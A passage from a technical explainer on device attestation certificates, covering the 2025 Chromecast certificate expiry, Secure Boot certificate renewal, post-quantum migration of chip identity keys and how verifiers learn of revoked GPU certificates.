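On Sunday 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and the related Chromecast Audio began to fail this check around the world. Cyber Security News named the cause as an intermediate certificate called Chromecast ICA 3, valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025. According to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos*, nobody at Google seemed to have renewed it in ten years. Owners could neither play video nor set up a device. Google (2025) posted updates on its support forum as the repair went on:

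- **10 March:** Google acknowledged the fault and warned owners not to do a factory reset.
- **11 March:** it had found the cause, which it didn't name.
- **13 March:** it began sending a fix to devices that were online.
- **17 March:** it declared the fault fixed for devices that their owners hadn't reset.
- **20 March:** the new version of its Home app, which reset devices needed, was due to reach all users that day.

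Google did not say how many devices were affected, and guesses on the forum range from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. Fortune (2015) reported that Google had sold over 20 million Chromecasts by October 2015, but Google had unveiled the second generation only the week before, so most of those were an earlier model.

CyberInsider reports that a Reddit user who examined the fix found one significant change, a new intermediate certificate that runs to 2045 and contains the same key as the old one. The signatures on the devices' own certificates therefore still matched, and Google didn't have to reissue any of them. Changing the apps to ignore the date would have been slower because, as TechIssuesToday points out, every iOS app that can play to a Chromecast, such as Spotify, contains its own copy of Google's code and would have needed its own update.

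Reset devices couldn't download the fix, because they had no internet connection until their owners set them up again, and setup included the failing check. Google had to change the Home app for these owners. Some finished setup sooner by setting their phone's clock back to a date before 9 March, which worked because the phone checked the certificate's dates against its own clock.

The same mistake would be easier to fix on an H100, because its driver supplies the intermediate certificates and NVIDIA could ship new ones in an update. The update would still take weeks to reach every data centre, and offline sites would get it last.

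### The Secure Boot certificates of 2011

Microsoft faced a larger expiry in 2026 and had planned for it. Secure Boot is a check in the firmware of PCs and servers that stops untrusted software from running before the operating system loads. The firmware stores certificates for the CAs whose signatures it accepts. These certificates don't identify the machine, but like a chip's chain they went into hardware at the factory and had to last for years. All Windows machines since Windows 8 have carried the same Microsoft set from 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the dates:

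| 2011 certificate | End date | What it signs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June 2026 | Updates to the lists of allowed and blocked software | One 2023 certificate |
| UEFI CA | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders and the start-up code on add-in cards | Two 2023 certificates, one for each job |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader | One 2023 certificate |

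A machine that missed the replacement still starts, because its firmware still accepts the old signatures, and it still gets ordinary Windows updates. But it can't receive new protections for the start-up process, such as additions to the list of blocked boot loaders. That list guards against malware like BlackLotus, discovered in 2023, which got past Secure Boot by using old, flawed boot loaders that Microsoft had signed.

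Microsoft had been replacing the certificates since 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director calling this one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows world, across "millions of unique device configurations". The number of individual machines must be far higher, since many share a configuration. A meaningful number of PCs still lacked the new certificates when the June dates passed, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), and in July Microsoft said it would keep installing them over the coming months.

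AI servers needed the change too. From February 2026, NVIDIA signs new firmware for its BlueField-3 processors and ConnectX-7 network cards only under the 2023 certificates. With Secure Boot on, a server loads the new start-up code on these cards only if it trusts Microsoft's new certificate for add-in cards. Dell's newest generation of servers already had the 2023 certificates, and Dell planned to add them to three older generations through firmware updates by the end of 2025. If a data centre updated its network cards before its servers, the cards' start-up code might no longer load.

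Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates that machines use to recognise its update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, and that some versions of Windows will need manual work.

The Chromecast apps rejected devices over an expired certificate, while Secure Boot firmware keeps accepting what the old CAs signed. A relying party could also choose to accept GPUs with expired certificates, since NVIDIA's attestation result reports "expired" separately from "revoked". But issuers may drop expired certificates from their revocation lists, so the relying party might accept a chip whose certificate the manufacturer had revoked years earlier.

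### A permanent key with short-lived certificates

Android phones have moved to permanent keys with short-lived certificates. Phone makers used to install the same private attestation key in a large batch of phones at the factory, so that the key couldn't identify one owner. Some of these keys leaked, and anyone with a copy could make a modified phone look like an untouched one. Revoking a leaked key also stopped every legitimate phone in the batch from passing attestation. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that owners couldn't fix this themselves and needed a repair by the manufacturer.

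Android Developers Blog (2022) announced the new scheme, Remote Key Provisioning, as an option in Android 12 and a requirement from Android 13. It works roughly like this:

1. The phone's secure hardware generates a permanent key pair. The factory reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. Once in use, the phone generates fresh attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, with a signature from its permanent key.
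3. Google checks the signature against the public key from the factory and returns short-lived certificates.
4. The phone repeats steps 2 and 3 before they run out.

The factory never handles a private key, so it can't leak one. If a software flaw exposes a phone's attestation keys, Google can certify new keys once the phone has the repaired software.

The scheme also makes it easier to replace a root. Google introduced a new root for Android attestation in 2026, and according to Bayton, an Android documentation site, verifiers without it have rejected most modern phones since 10 April. Those phones got new certificates over the internet. Older phones with factory keys can't do this, so they stay under the old root indefinitely and verifiers have to keep both roots.

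Short lifetimes don't entirely replace revocation, because a stolen key remains useful until its certificate expires. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* still instructs verifiers to check the revocation status of every certificate in the chain.

### Accelerators without an internet connection

An accelerator could use the same method, with its device identity key in place of the phone's permanent key. The manufacturer would need a complete list of public keys from its factories and a service that issued certificates for as long as the chips were in use. It could also withdraw trust from a chip without publishing anything, by declining to renew its certificate.

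Data centres would then depend on reaching that service. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs with 30-day certificates and renews each certificate after 20 days, or 500 a day. If the connection fails, the first certificates expire after 10 days and the last after 30. With 90-day certificates renewed after 60 days, the site could lose its connection for 30 days before any GPU failed attestation, but a thief with a stolen key would have up to 90 days to use it.

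Some sites have no outside connection because the owner keeps the network physically separate, or "air-gapped", for security. Staff there would have to collect the chips' signing requests, carry them out on a disk or USB stick, and bring the certificates back before the old ones expired. This would be a smaller change for sites that already attest Intel processors. A PCK certificate lasts seven years, but the version data and revocation lists that verifiers compare it with expire every 30 days, so someone already has to bring in fresh copies each month.

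Spare parts add to the work. A GPU that has spent a year on a shelf would have an expired certificate and need a new one before it could pass attestation. The service would have to accept a request signed by the permanent key alone. Otherwise, the GPU would be stuck, like a reset Chromecast.

An air-gapped site also has to keep its own clock. An operator who controls the verifier can set the date back, as the Chromecast owners did, and accept long-expired certificates. That is harmless if the operator is checking its own hardware. But a customer or inspector relying on the result would want the verifier to take the time from a source the operator can't change.

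An owner that needs short-lived certificates only for itself could have its own CA issue a new owner certificate every few weeks over the internal network, instead of using the manufacturer's service. Outside customers would gain little from this, because they would have to trust the owner's CA.

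## Can keys fused into a chip be moved to post-quantum signatures?

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), the standard for querying a device's certificates and measurements, recommends an end date in the year 9999 for the factory certificate in slot 0. A certificate can stay trustworthy that long only if nobody breaks its signature algorithm. But today's GPUs and server processors rely on elliptic-curve signatures, and AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA, an older scheme. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge both kinds of signature.

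Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that can break today's signatures. Vought (2026) writes in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memo to federal agencies, that one may arrive in the coming decade. Manufacturers can design new chips to use post-quantum signatures, which should withstand such a computer. Whether a chip already in a data centre can switch to them depends on which code can access the secret in its fuses and whether the manufacturer kept a copy.

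### What an attacker could forge

A quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key $d$ from the public key $Q = dG$ by looking for repeats in this function:

$$f(a, b) = aG + bQ = (a + bd)G$$

The value of $f(a, b)$ depends only on $a + bd$, so many different inputs give the same point. For example, if the multiples of $G$ on a toy curve repeat every 13 steps and $f(7, 2)$ equals $f(4, 0)$, then $7 + 2d$ and 4 leave the same remainder after division by 13, so $d$ must be 5.

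On P-384, a curve NVIDIA uses, an ordinary computer would need about $2^{192}$ steps to find such a pair. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, calculates $f$ on a quantum state that combines all the inputs. It then uses a Fourier transform to find how $f$ repeats, which reveals $d$ after a few runs.

The attacker needs only the public key, and a chip hands that to anyone who attests it. With the matching private key, he could forge different things depending on whose key it was:

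- **A device identity key:** software could pass attestation as that chip.
- **A provisioner, model or root key:** he could certify chips that never existed.
- **A key that signs revocation answers:** he could report a revoked chip as good, or a good one as revoked.
- **A key that signs firmware or reference values:** he could get altered firmware onto a chip, or get a verifier to approve it.

An attacker with a quantum computer would have to break each key separately, so the root key is the obvious target. Breaking it would let the attacker certify any number of fake chips, whereas breaking one GPU's key would only let them impersonate that GPU.

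The fused secret itself would survive a quantum attack, because Shor's algorithm doesn't work on hash functions or HMAC. Regenscheid (2026), in slides from the US standards agency NIST, notes that hash functions and other symmetric algorithms of at least 128-bit strength stay approved. An attacker who calculated a chip's private identity key still couldn't work back to the secret it was derived from.

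Post-quantum signatures are also less urgent than post-quantum encryption in one respect. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, but forging a signature later can't change a decision a verifier has already made. Chips have much less of this extra time, because one that ships in 2027 with no post-quantum code may still be running in 2034.

### The US deadlines

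| Rule | Who has to follow it | Date for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft transition plan | Users of NIST's standards | No elliptic-curve or RSA signatures after 2035 |
| NSA's CNSA 2.0 | National security systems | New purchases from 2027, all systems by 2031 |
| Executive Order 14412 | The most important other federal systems | 31 December 2031 |
| Planned procurement rule | Certain federal contractors | 31 December 2030 |

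NIST's plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), discourages the weakest signatures after 2030 and bans all quantum-vulnerable ones after 2035. P-384 is in the stronger group, so only the 2035 date affects it. The publication list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still showed the plan as a draft in August 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets stricter rules for military and intelligence systems in a list of algorithms called CNSA 2.0, the current version of which Stern (2026) presented in March. For general signatures, it allows only ML-DSA-87, the strongest form of NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme. It also allows two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. These two would be a poor fit for attestation because each private key can sign only a limited number of times, and the signer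 must never reuse a one-time part of the key. A chip that lost its record of which parts it had used after a power cut could reuse one and expose its key.

The NSA's requirements bind only national security systems and the vendors that supply them (NSA, 2024). Even there, according to *The 2027 Procurement Gate*, products already validated against certain NSA-recognised profiles stay approved for the life of that validation.

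The main change in 2026 was an executive order of 22 June that requires agencies to move their high-value and high-impact systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, four years before NIST's proposed cut-off (Federal Register, 2026). It also gives procurement officials until 19 December to propose a rule for contractors.

Vought's memo, issued two days later, requires agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers can't impersonate devices. Agencies must also prioritize replacing systems that can't support the new algorithms. An agency that runs GPUs with purely elliptic-curve identities in a high-impact system would therefore have to migrate them, replace them or stop relying on their certificates. The remaining federal systems have until 2035.

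None of this binds a private cloud company with private customers, but it gives manufacturers a reason to change because they sell the same accelerators to both markets.

### Why the new certificates are so much larger

ML-DSA works rather like the Schnorr scheme, with large grids of numbers in place of curve points. The private key consists of two lists of small numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The public key is a random-looking matrix $A$ and the list $t = As_1 + s_2$. To sign, the chip picks a random list $y$ and hashes a rounded version of $Ay$ with the message to get a challenge $c$. It then computes

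$$z = y + cs_1$$

The checker calculates $Az - ct$, which equals $Ay - cs_2$. Because $s_2$ is small, this rounds to almost the same value as $Ay$, and the signature includes a short hint that corrects the difference. If $z$ is too large, it could reveal something about $s_1$, so the chip discards it and tries again. Signing time therefore varies. *Adapting Constrained Devices for PQC* (Reddy, 2026), an internet standards draft, includes advice on how to measure it on small devices.

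An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long. Most of that is $z$, a list of 1,792 numbers of 20 bits each, which takes up 4,480 bytes. The challenge adds 64 bytes and the hint 83.

The next table gives the size of a five-certificate chain like the H100's, where each certificate holds one public key and one signature. Each total includes an assumed 500 bytes per certificate for names, dates and other fields, plus SPDM's 52-byte header.

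| Bytes | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 96 | 1,952 | 2,592 |
| Signature | 96 | 3,309 | 4,627 |
| Five keys and five signatures | 960 | 26,305 | 36,095 |
| Whole chain | 3,512 | 28,857 | 38,647 |

The ML-DSA sizes are those in NIST's final standard, FIPS 204. Regenscheid's slides show a pre-standard figure of 4,595 bytes for the largest signature. Vought's memo estimates ML-DSA signatures at one to two kilobytes, but even the smallest version's are 2,420 bytes.

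SPDM can handle chains of this size. The older 16-bit length fields in the request for a certificate chain allow at most 65,535 bytes, and an ML-DSA-87 chain takes up 59% of that. By the same estimate, up to eight ML-DSA-87 certificates would fit, enough for the six on a ConnectX-9. SPDM's current version adds 32-bit fields for longer chains. Chains signed with SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based scheme, could need them, because five signatures of 30,000 bytes each would total 150,000 bytes.

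Small buffers slow the transfer of post-quantum certificates and signatures. In DMTF's example, a device that can send only 2,048 bytes at a time would need two messages for the elliptic-curve chain and 19 for the ML-DSA-87 one. A verifier can avoid most repeat downloads by asking for a hash of each chain first and fetching only new ones. But the chip sends a fresh signature with every attestation report, and an ML-DSA-87 signature alone is too big for that buffer. The device would have to split the report into chunks, which SPDM has supported only since version 1.2.

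Finding enough storage is harder. Eight full certificate slots would take about 309,000 bytes instead of 28,000. Manufacturers that follow CHIPS Alliance's advice to store the certificate's signature in fuses would need 37,016 fuse bits for an ML-DSA-87 signature, compared with 768 for P-384. Flash memory would be cheaper, but the chip could lose its certificate in a board repair.

### Specifications and products

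SPDM 1.4, from May 2025, was the first version to support ML-DSA. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), a device can now have a separate bank of up to eight slots for each signature algorithm. A chip could keep its elliptic-curve chains in one bank and its ML-DSA chains in another.

Some security engineers want a hybrid, in which a verifier accepts a message only if both an elliptic-curve and an ML-DSA signature pass, in case someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA. SPDM 1.4 can't negotiate the two algorithms together, so checking both signatures would require attesting the chip twice. Adding the elliptic-curve keys and signatures to an ML-DSA-87 certificate chain would make it only about 3% larger, but hybrids add complexity, and Vought calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

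Caliptra added post-quantum signatures in version 2.0. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* lists support for ML-DSA signatures on firmware, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes an extension of the layered key derivation to post-quantum keys. One fused secret can then produce both an elliptic-curve identity and an ML-DSA one. Version 2.1 followed in October 2025, with protection against attackers who infer a key from signals such as a chip's power use (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Both versions are designs that a company still has to build into a chip and manufacture.

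Version 1.85 of the TPM specification adds ML-DSA. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* announces software that can use the new commands but can't add them to a TPM that lacks them. IETF's *ML-DSA in Certificates* (2025) specifies how to use ML-DSA in X.509 certificates and revocation lists. *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, July 2026) is a draft of rules for national security systems. A July 2025 proposal to IEEE 802 would add ML-DSA to the standard for device identities.

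The hardware in use is further behind. NVIDIA lists ECDSA P-384 as the only signature algorithm for every attesting part of a GB200 switch tray, including the TPM. All except the TPM use SPDM 1.1, which came out before the protocol supported ML-DSA or could split large messages. Among processor keys, Intel's PCK uses the smaller P-256 curve, and AMD's VCEK uses P-384 and is certified by an RSA intermediate.

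NVIDIA and AMD helped found Caliptra, but that doesn't commit either company to a date for an accelerator with an ML-DSA identity. NVIDIA has put its Vera Rubin racks into full production and promises hardware-level attestation for them. A buyer can check which algorithms the attestation uses by looking at the certificates, since every X.509 certificate lists the type of key it contains and the algorithm used to sign it. The buyer needs to check the whole chain, because a chip with an elliptic-curve device key could still be impersonated even if the root used ML-DSA.

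### Deriving a new key from the same secret

ML-DSA creates a key pair from a 32-byte seed, so an older chip needs nothing new in its fuses. It could produce the seed by using HMAC to combine its device secret with a new label. But on a chip that follows DICE, only the ROM can reach the secret, and nobody can add ML-DSA to a ROM after manufacture.

Firmware could instead derive the ML-DSA key from the value it receives. But every update to the first firmware changes that value, as when 301 became 140 in the earlier toy example, so the ML-DSA key would change too. Only the elliptic-curve identity key could certify each new ML-DSA key, so an attacker who broke it could certify one of his own.

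Some chips might be able to move to post-quantum signatures through a software or firmware update. In Graphcore's prototype, updatable firmware handles the card identity key, so an update could probably derive a second one. Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave is software that derives the PCK from a value supplied by the processor, so Intel could probably write a version that derives an ML-DSA key from the same value. NVIDIA might be able to migrate the H100 with an update if the chip's internal security processor has updatable firmware that can read the fused key.

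If an update can read the chip's secret to derive a post-quantum key, a malicious update that got past the signature check could copy that secret.

### Having the old key vouch for a new one

A chip can also generate a new ML-DSA key and use its old identity to introduce it. This is re-enrolment, and it would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer releases firmware that can generate ML-DSA keys.
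2. The chip creates a key pair and asks for a certificate. Its elliptic-curve attestation key signs the request, along with a nonce from the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer checks the old chain and the firmware measurements.
4. Its new post-quantum CA signs a certificate for the ML-DSA key.
5. Once the fleet has moved, verifiers stop accepting the old chain.

Steps 2 to 4 have to happen while the old algorithm is still secure. Once it is broken, an attacker could calculate a chip's old private key from its certificate and enrol a key made on a laptop in the chip's place. A GPU kept in storage until then would miss the migration, as would, probably, a smuggled GPU whose owner avoided contact with NVIDIA.

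The chip also needs a way to keep the new private key. If it derives the key from its firmware, the old version has to certify the next version's key before each update, and a failed update could leave the chip without a certified key. If it stores the key in flash, it should encrypt the key under a value that only approved firmware can calculate. Otherwise, an attacker who broke an elliptic-curve firmware-signing key could load their own firmware and read the private key.

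Step 5 is easy to neglect. An IETF draft warns that post-quantum certificates don't prevent downgrade attacks while relying parties still accept old ones. SPDM normally detects tampering with the choice of algorithm, because the chip signs a record of the whole conversation. But an attacker who could forge elliptic-curve signatures would choose that algorithm and sign a false record, so the verifier has to refuse elliptic-curve signatures outright.

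### Re-signing from the manufacturer's records

The manufacturer has a list of the public keys it certified, and it could sign them all again with ML-DSA without contacting the chips. The new certificates would stop an attacker with a quantum computer from forging identities for chips that don't exist. But the certified keys would still be elliptic-curve keys, so the attacker could calculate the private half of any of them and impersonate a real GPU. Re-signing would force the attacker to break one key per chip instead of one for the whole fleet, which might delay attacks if quantum computers were scarce and slow.

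Re-signing works much better if the manufacturer kept a copy of each device secret. It could then certify the new ML-DSA keys in advance, provided the chip's code could derive them. AMD may have kept such copies, since its service can supply a VCEK certificate for a given chip and firmware version on request.

A copy of the secret could even rescue a chip after the break. Suppose the chip's firmware receives the value $C$ from DICE and generates a new ML-DSA public key $P$. It sends the manufacturer $P$ together with

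$$\mathrm{HMAC}(C, P)$$

The manufacturer calculates $C$ from its copy of the secret and the hash of the approved firmware, then checks the result. A quantum computer wouldn't help a forger much, because no public key reveals $C$. This method would require firmware that can use $C$ in this way, and it wouldn't work for chips that generate their own secrets.

### Proving that a signature came before the break

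A certificate's dates don't prove when it was signed, because the signer chooses them. An attacker who broke an elliptic-curve CA key in 2034 could issue a certificate dated 2027, and no check on the certificate alone would show that it was backdated.

The same goes for anything else that only an old key has signed, including owner certificates and Intel's ownership endorsements. An auditor might have stored attestation reports from 2027 to show which GPUs were in a data centre that year. By 2035, a company could claim that the auditor had forged them, and the signatures would no longer prove otherwise.

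Before quantum computers can break the old signature scheme, each signed statement needs a timestamp that they can't forge. A timestamping service can hash the old statement, add the time and sign both with ML-DSA. An entry in a public certificate log could do the same job if the log used post-quantum signatures. A later verifier would accept the old signature only if the timestamp predates the break.

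A certificate that the manufacturer signs with ML-DSA during re-enrolment needs no separate timestamp. Its signature will remain secure after quantum computers can forge classical ones, so a verifier only has to trust that the manufacturer re-enrolled the chip before then.

The public may not know when a quantum computer first breaks elliptic-curve signatures, because a government that built the first such machine would have good reason to keep it secret. Verifiers would have to set a cut-off well before the earliest plausible date and reject any elliptic-curve statement without proof that it was signed before the cut-off.

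### Which parts can change

Vought defines cryptographic agility as the ability to switch algorithms with minimal disruption. An accelerator's agility depends on which parts can be replaced after manufacture and which are fixed in its read-only memory or fuses.

| Part | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|
| The verifier's roots and accepted algorithms | Yes, with a software update |
| The manufacturer's CAs | Yes, but verifiers need the new root first |
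| Certificates that come with a driver or firmware image | Yes, with the next release |
| Attestation protocol and signing code | Usually, if the firmware is updatable and has enough memory |
| Factory certificate in write-protected memory | No, but a spare slot may hold a new one |
| Code that derives the device identity key | No, if it is in ROM |
| Code that checks the first firmware's signature | No, if it is in ROM |
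| The device secret | No, but it doesn't need to |

The firmware check deserves as much attention as the identity key, because every migration by update relies on it. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's fuses contain a hash covering both an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum key for signing firmware. The manufacturer can also revoke individual keys using fuse bits, four for ML-DSA keys and 32 for LMS keys. It can therefore replace a stolen firmware key in the field, but a new algorithm would need a new ROM.

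Putting ML-DSA in ROM also has a drawback, because the manufacturer can't patch a flaw found later in the scheme or in the ROM's code for it. Caliptra's designers partly hedge against this by keeping the elliptic-curve identity alongside the ML-DSA one, so a relying party could ask for both.

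## How does a verifier learn that a certificate has been revoked?

A revoked certificate looks the same as it did before, and its signature still verifies. The verifier has to get the news from the issuer, which can pass it on in four ways:

| Method | Longest delay once the issuer acts | Who needs a connection | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded list (CRL) | Until the saved list expires | Whoever downloads the list | Who downloaded the list, but not which chip they were checking |
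| Online query (OCSP) | Close to none with a nonce; up to a day if the verifier accepts NVIDIA's saved answers | The verifier, or a cache that asks for it | Which certificate someone asked about, and when |
| Refusal to renew | The rest of the certificate's life | The chip's operator, at each renewal | Which chips are in use and who is renewing them |
| Version status | Until the saved version data expires, 30 days at Intel | Whoever downloads the data | At Intel, which processor model the data is for |

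These delays apply only when a verifier checks. If the hospital's key server attests a GPU on Monday and NVIDIA revokes the certificate on Tuesday, the GPU can keep processing the records it already has until somebody attests it again.

### Downloading a list

Intel publishes three CRLs for its server processors. The root CA signs one that covers the certificates it issued, which are those of the two intermediates and of the key that signs version data. The Platform CA and the Processor CA each sign one for the machines they certified. To check a two-processor server, a verifier needs the root's list and the Platform CA's, and handles them like this:

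1. It reads the list's address from the certificate and downloads the list, or takes a copy from the operator.
2. It checks the list's signature with the public key of the CA that issued the certificate.
3. It checks that the list's "next update" date hasn't passed.
4. It searches the list for the certificate's serial number.
5. It repeats these steps for the intermediate's certificate, using the root's list.

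An operator who wants to hide a revocation could supply an old list, but only until that list's "next update" date. Intel also numbers its lists, so a verifier that stores the number of the last list it received can reject an older list before that date. Intel has to sign each list again before it expires, even if nothing has changed, and signing the root's list requires a key that Intel would otherwise keep locked away.

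Intel gives everyone the same revocation lists, so it can't tell which machine a customer is checking. An operator can also download the lists once for all its customers, so that they don't have to contact Intel.

Revoking an Intel machine may take more than one entry on the revocation list, because the machine has a separate PCK certificate for each security version. A machine with certificates for four versions would need four entries. Otherwise, an attacker who had the key for an unlisted version could keep using it.

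NVIDIA uses revocation lists for some of its certificates too. The IETF document on NVIDIA's reference files reproduces the signer's certificate for the ConnectX-7 network adapter. That certificate contains one address for downloading a revocation list and another for online queries.

### How long a list gets

An entry in a CRL holds the serial number of the revoked certificate, which can be up to 20 bytes long, and the date of revocation, which normally takes 13. Markers for the start and length of each field bring this to 39 bytes. For 100,000 revoked chips, at about 40 bytes each, the list comes to

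$$100{,}000 \times 40 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 4 MB. A reason code for each chip would add 14 bytes per entry and bring the total to about 5.3 MB.

One data centre could easily download a 4 MB revocation list every day. But a newly rented virtual machine has no saved list, and if 10,000 of them each fetched a copy, the issuer would have to send 40 GB. The issuer can reduce this by having each intermediate publish its own list, as Intel's do. With 20 intermediates, the average list would be 200 KB.

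The issuer could also revoke an intermediate CA, which takes a single entry in the root's list. Suppose all 100,000 bad chips came from an intermediate that had certified 250,000. Revoking the intermediate would replace 4 MB of entries with one of 40 bytes, but the 150,000 sound chips would also fail attestation. Revoking it over a single stolen chip key would make 249,999 sound chips fail.

If a thief has the intermediate certificate's key, the manufacturer has to revoke that certificate, because it can't list the serial numbers of fake chips it has never seen. It also can't reuse the old key, which Google did for the Chromecast, so every genuine chip needs a new certificate.

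### Asking about one certificate

NVIDIA's verifier normally uses OCSP. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100's device certificates and reference files since July 2023 and those of the NVSwitch chips since August 2024. A query works like this:

1. The verifier identifies the certificate by its serial number, a hash of its issuer's name and a hash of its issuer's public key.
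2. It adds a nonce and sends the request to NVIDIA's server.
3. The server returns a signed answer containing the certificate's status, the nonce, the time, and the period for which the answer is valid.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the dates, then reads the status.

One of the three possible status values is "good". Oracle's *Online Certificate Status Protocol* explains that this means the issuer hasn't revoked the certificate, but not necessarily that it ever issued it. A server that only checks a list of revocations could therefore return "good" for a fake GPU certificate signed with a stolen intermediate key. The server could catch the fake if it also had a record of every genuine certificate.

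"Revoked" covers both permanent revocation and a temporary hold. According to Nexus, which makes certificate software, "unknown" means the server can't answer, for instance because it doesn't recognise the issuer.

The sample exchange in NVIDIA's documentation checks the status of a certificate for reference files. The server answered "good" at 05:56:09 GMT on 11 September 2024 and listed the next update for the same time the next day, so the answer was valid for 24 hours. If NVIDIA had revoked the certificate at 06:00 on the 11th, a verifier with a saved copy of the answer could have kept accepting the certificate for another 23 hours and 56 minutes.

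That request had no nonce. A nonce ties the answer to a particular request, so nobody can pass off yesterday's answer as today's (Sharma, 2024, *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*). The sample command also makes OpenSSL, the cryptography program that runs it, skip verifying the answer's signature. The command is fine for seeing what an answer looks like, but a customer shouldn't use it for a real check.

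NVIDIA's own verification software is stricter and, by default, accepts only a "good" answer with a matching nonce, according to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*. A customer can switch off the nonce check to reuse saved answers, which is faster for a large fleet. NVIDIA then strongly recommends an encrypted connection, because it makes it harder for someone on the network to substitute an old answer.

The customer also chooses how long to save each answer. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that drops an answer after the customer's time limit or at the answer's next-update time, whichever comes first. A one-hour limit would reduce the possible delay from 24 hours to one.

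NVIDIA learns far more from these queries than Intel does from downloads of its lists. A request about a GPU's identity certificate contains a serial number unique to that GPU. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services, including OCSP, would require a key from a customer account and would rate-limit requests without one. NVIDIA can therefore tell which account asked about which GPU and when, even if the customer checks the GPU's report with local software.

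### Reasons and holds

An issuer can give a reason when it revokes a certificate. The X.509 standard has a short set of codes for this, including ones for a stolen key, a stolen CA key, a replaced certificate, a withdrawn privilege and a hold, but it has no code for a smuggled chip.

NVIDIA's attestation result gives one revocation status, and one reason if there is one, for each of the GPU's three certificate chains (identity, driver file and VBIOS file). A relying party could therefore learn that the identity chain contained a revoked certificate, but not whether it was the GPU's own certificate or an intermediate certificate that thousands of GPUs depend on.

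According to its documentation, NVIDIA puts the certificate for a driver's or VBIOS's reference file on hold to mark the software as an early-access version. Attestation then fails unless the customer has chosen to allow holds. PyPI, the site that distributes NVIDIA's Python tools, lists this setting as off by default. If a customer allows holds, the result contains a warning.

This is a convenient way to keep pre-release software out of production, since NVIDIA could lift the hold on release day without signing anything again. But the same status could also mark a GPU as stolen. NVIDIA describes the setting that accepts held certificates in terms of reference files. If the setting also applied to a GPU's identity certificate, a customer who turned it on to test a new driver would start accepting GPUs that NVIDIA had put on hold because they were stolen.

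### Refusing to renew

The issuer can also refuse to renew a chip's short-lived certificate. When the operator requests renewal, the issuer checks the chip against its own records and declines if it no longer trusts the chip. Verifiers reject the chip once the old certificate expires.

An issuer can revoke a chip's certificate by refusing to renew it and letting it expire. With 30-day certificates renewed after 20 days, expiry would come 20 days after the issuer's decision on average. Verifiers need only an accurate clock to detect this, so customers can check the chip without contacting the issuer. The operator does contact the issuer regularly to renew, and if renewals stop, the chip could be broken, in storage or held by someone who doesn't want to be found.

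Refusing to renew a certificate is also less visible than adding it to a public revocation list. An operator whose renewals fail may not know at first whether the issuer is refusing them or has a server outage, and outsiders see nothing until the certificate expires.

NVIDIA couldn't use this method for its current GPUs without replacing their certificates, which are valid until the year 9999.

### Judging the version instead of the chip

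When a security hole affects a whole processor generation, the issuer doesn't need to list every machine. It can declare the old firmware version unsafe. A verifier checks an Intel machine's version roughly as follows:

1. It reads a model code and the component version numbers from the PCK certificate.
2. It gets Intel's signed version data for that model, which lists combinations of version numbers from newest to oldest and gives each a status.
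3. It goes down the list to the first combination that the machine meets or exceeds in every component.
4. It reports that status, and the relying party decides whether to accept it.

Take a simplified machine with two components, at versions 7 and 4, and this list:

| Component 1 | Component 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | Up to date |
| 6 | 4 | Out of date |
| 3 | 2 | Revoked |

The machine counts as out of date because its second component is at version 4, which is too low for the top row, however new its first component is. If researchers found a way to steal keys from version 4 of the second component, Intel could change the middle row's status to "revoked". Every machine in that row would get the new status as soon as verifiers fetched the new data.

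If a version rule rejects a machine for outdated firmware, the owner can install the update, which gives the machine a new PCK and lets it get a new certificate. A chip revoked by serial number can't be restored this way. But a version rule can't revoke just one stolen key, and it doesn't help if a firmware update can't fix the vulnerability.

The model code identifies only the type of processor, so Intel learns little from a request for version data. Requests for PCK certificates do identify a machine, but the operator can make those in advance.

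An AMD processor can't claim newer firmware than it has, because its signing key, the VCEK, changes with the firmware version. The relying party normally sets its own minimum version, based on AMD's security bulletins.

NVIDIA gets a similar effect by revoking the certificate for a driver's or VBIOS's reference file. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked status for this certificate means the software is no longer usable and the customer has to switch to another version. If the revoked certificate belongs to the GPU's own chain, the guide recommends that the customer stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

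### When no answer arrives

The verifier needs a rule for what to do when the status server doesn't respond. Web browsers have often accepted the certificate anyway, because a user who can't open any websites will blame the browser. That policy is much riskier for a rented GPU, because the cloud company runs the network and a dishonest one could get a revoked GPU accepted by blocking the query.

NVIDIA's guide for its Python tools lists separate error codes for a failed revocation query, a "revoked" answer and an "unknown" answer. In all three cases the remote service returns an empty result, so the hospital's key server would not release its decryption keys.

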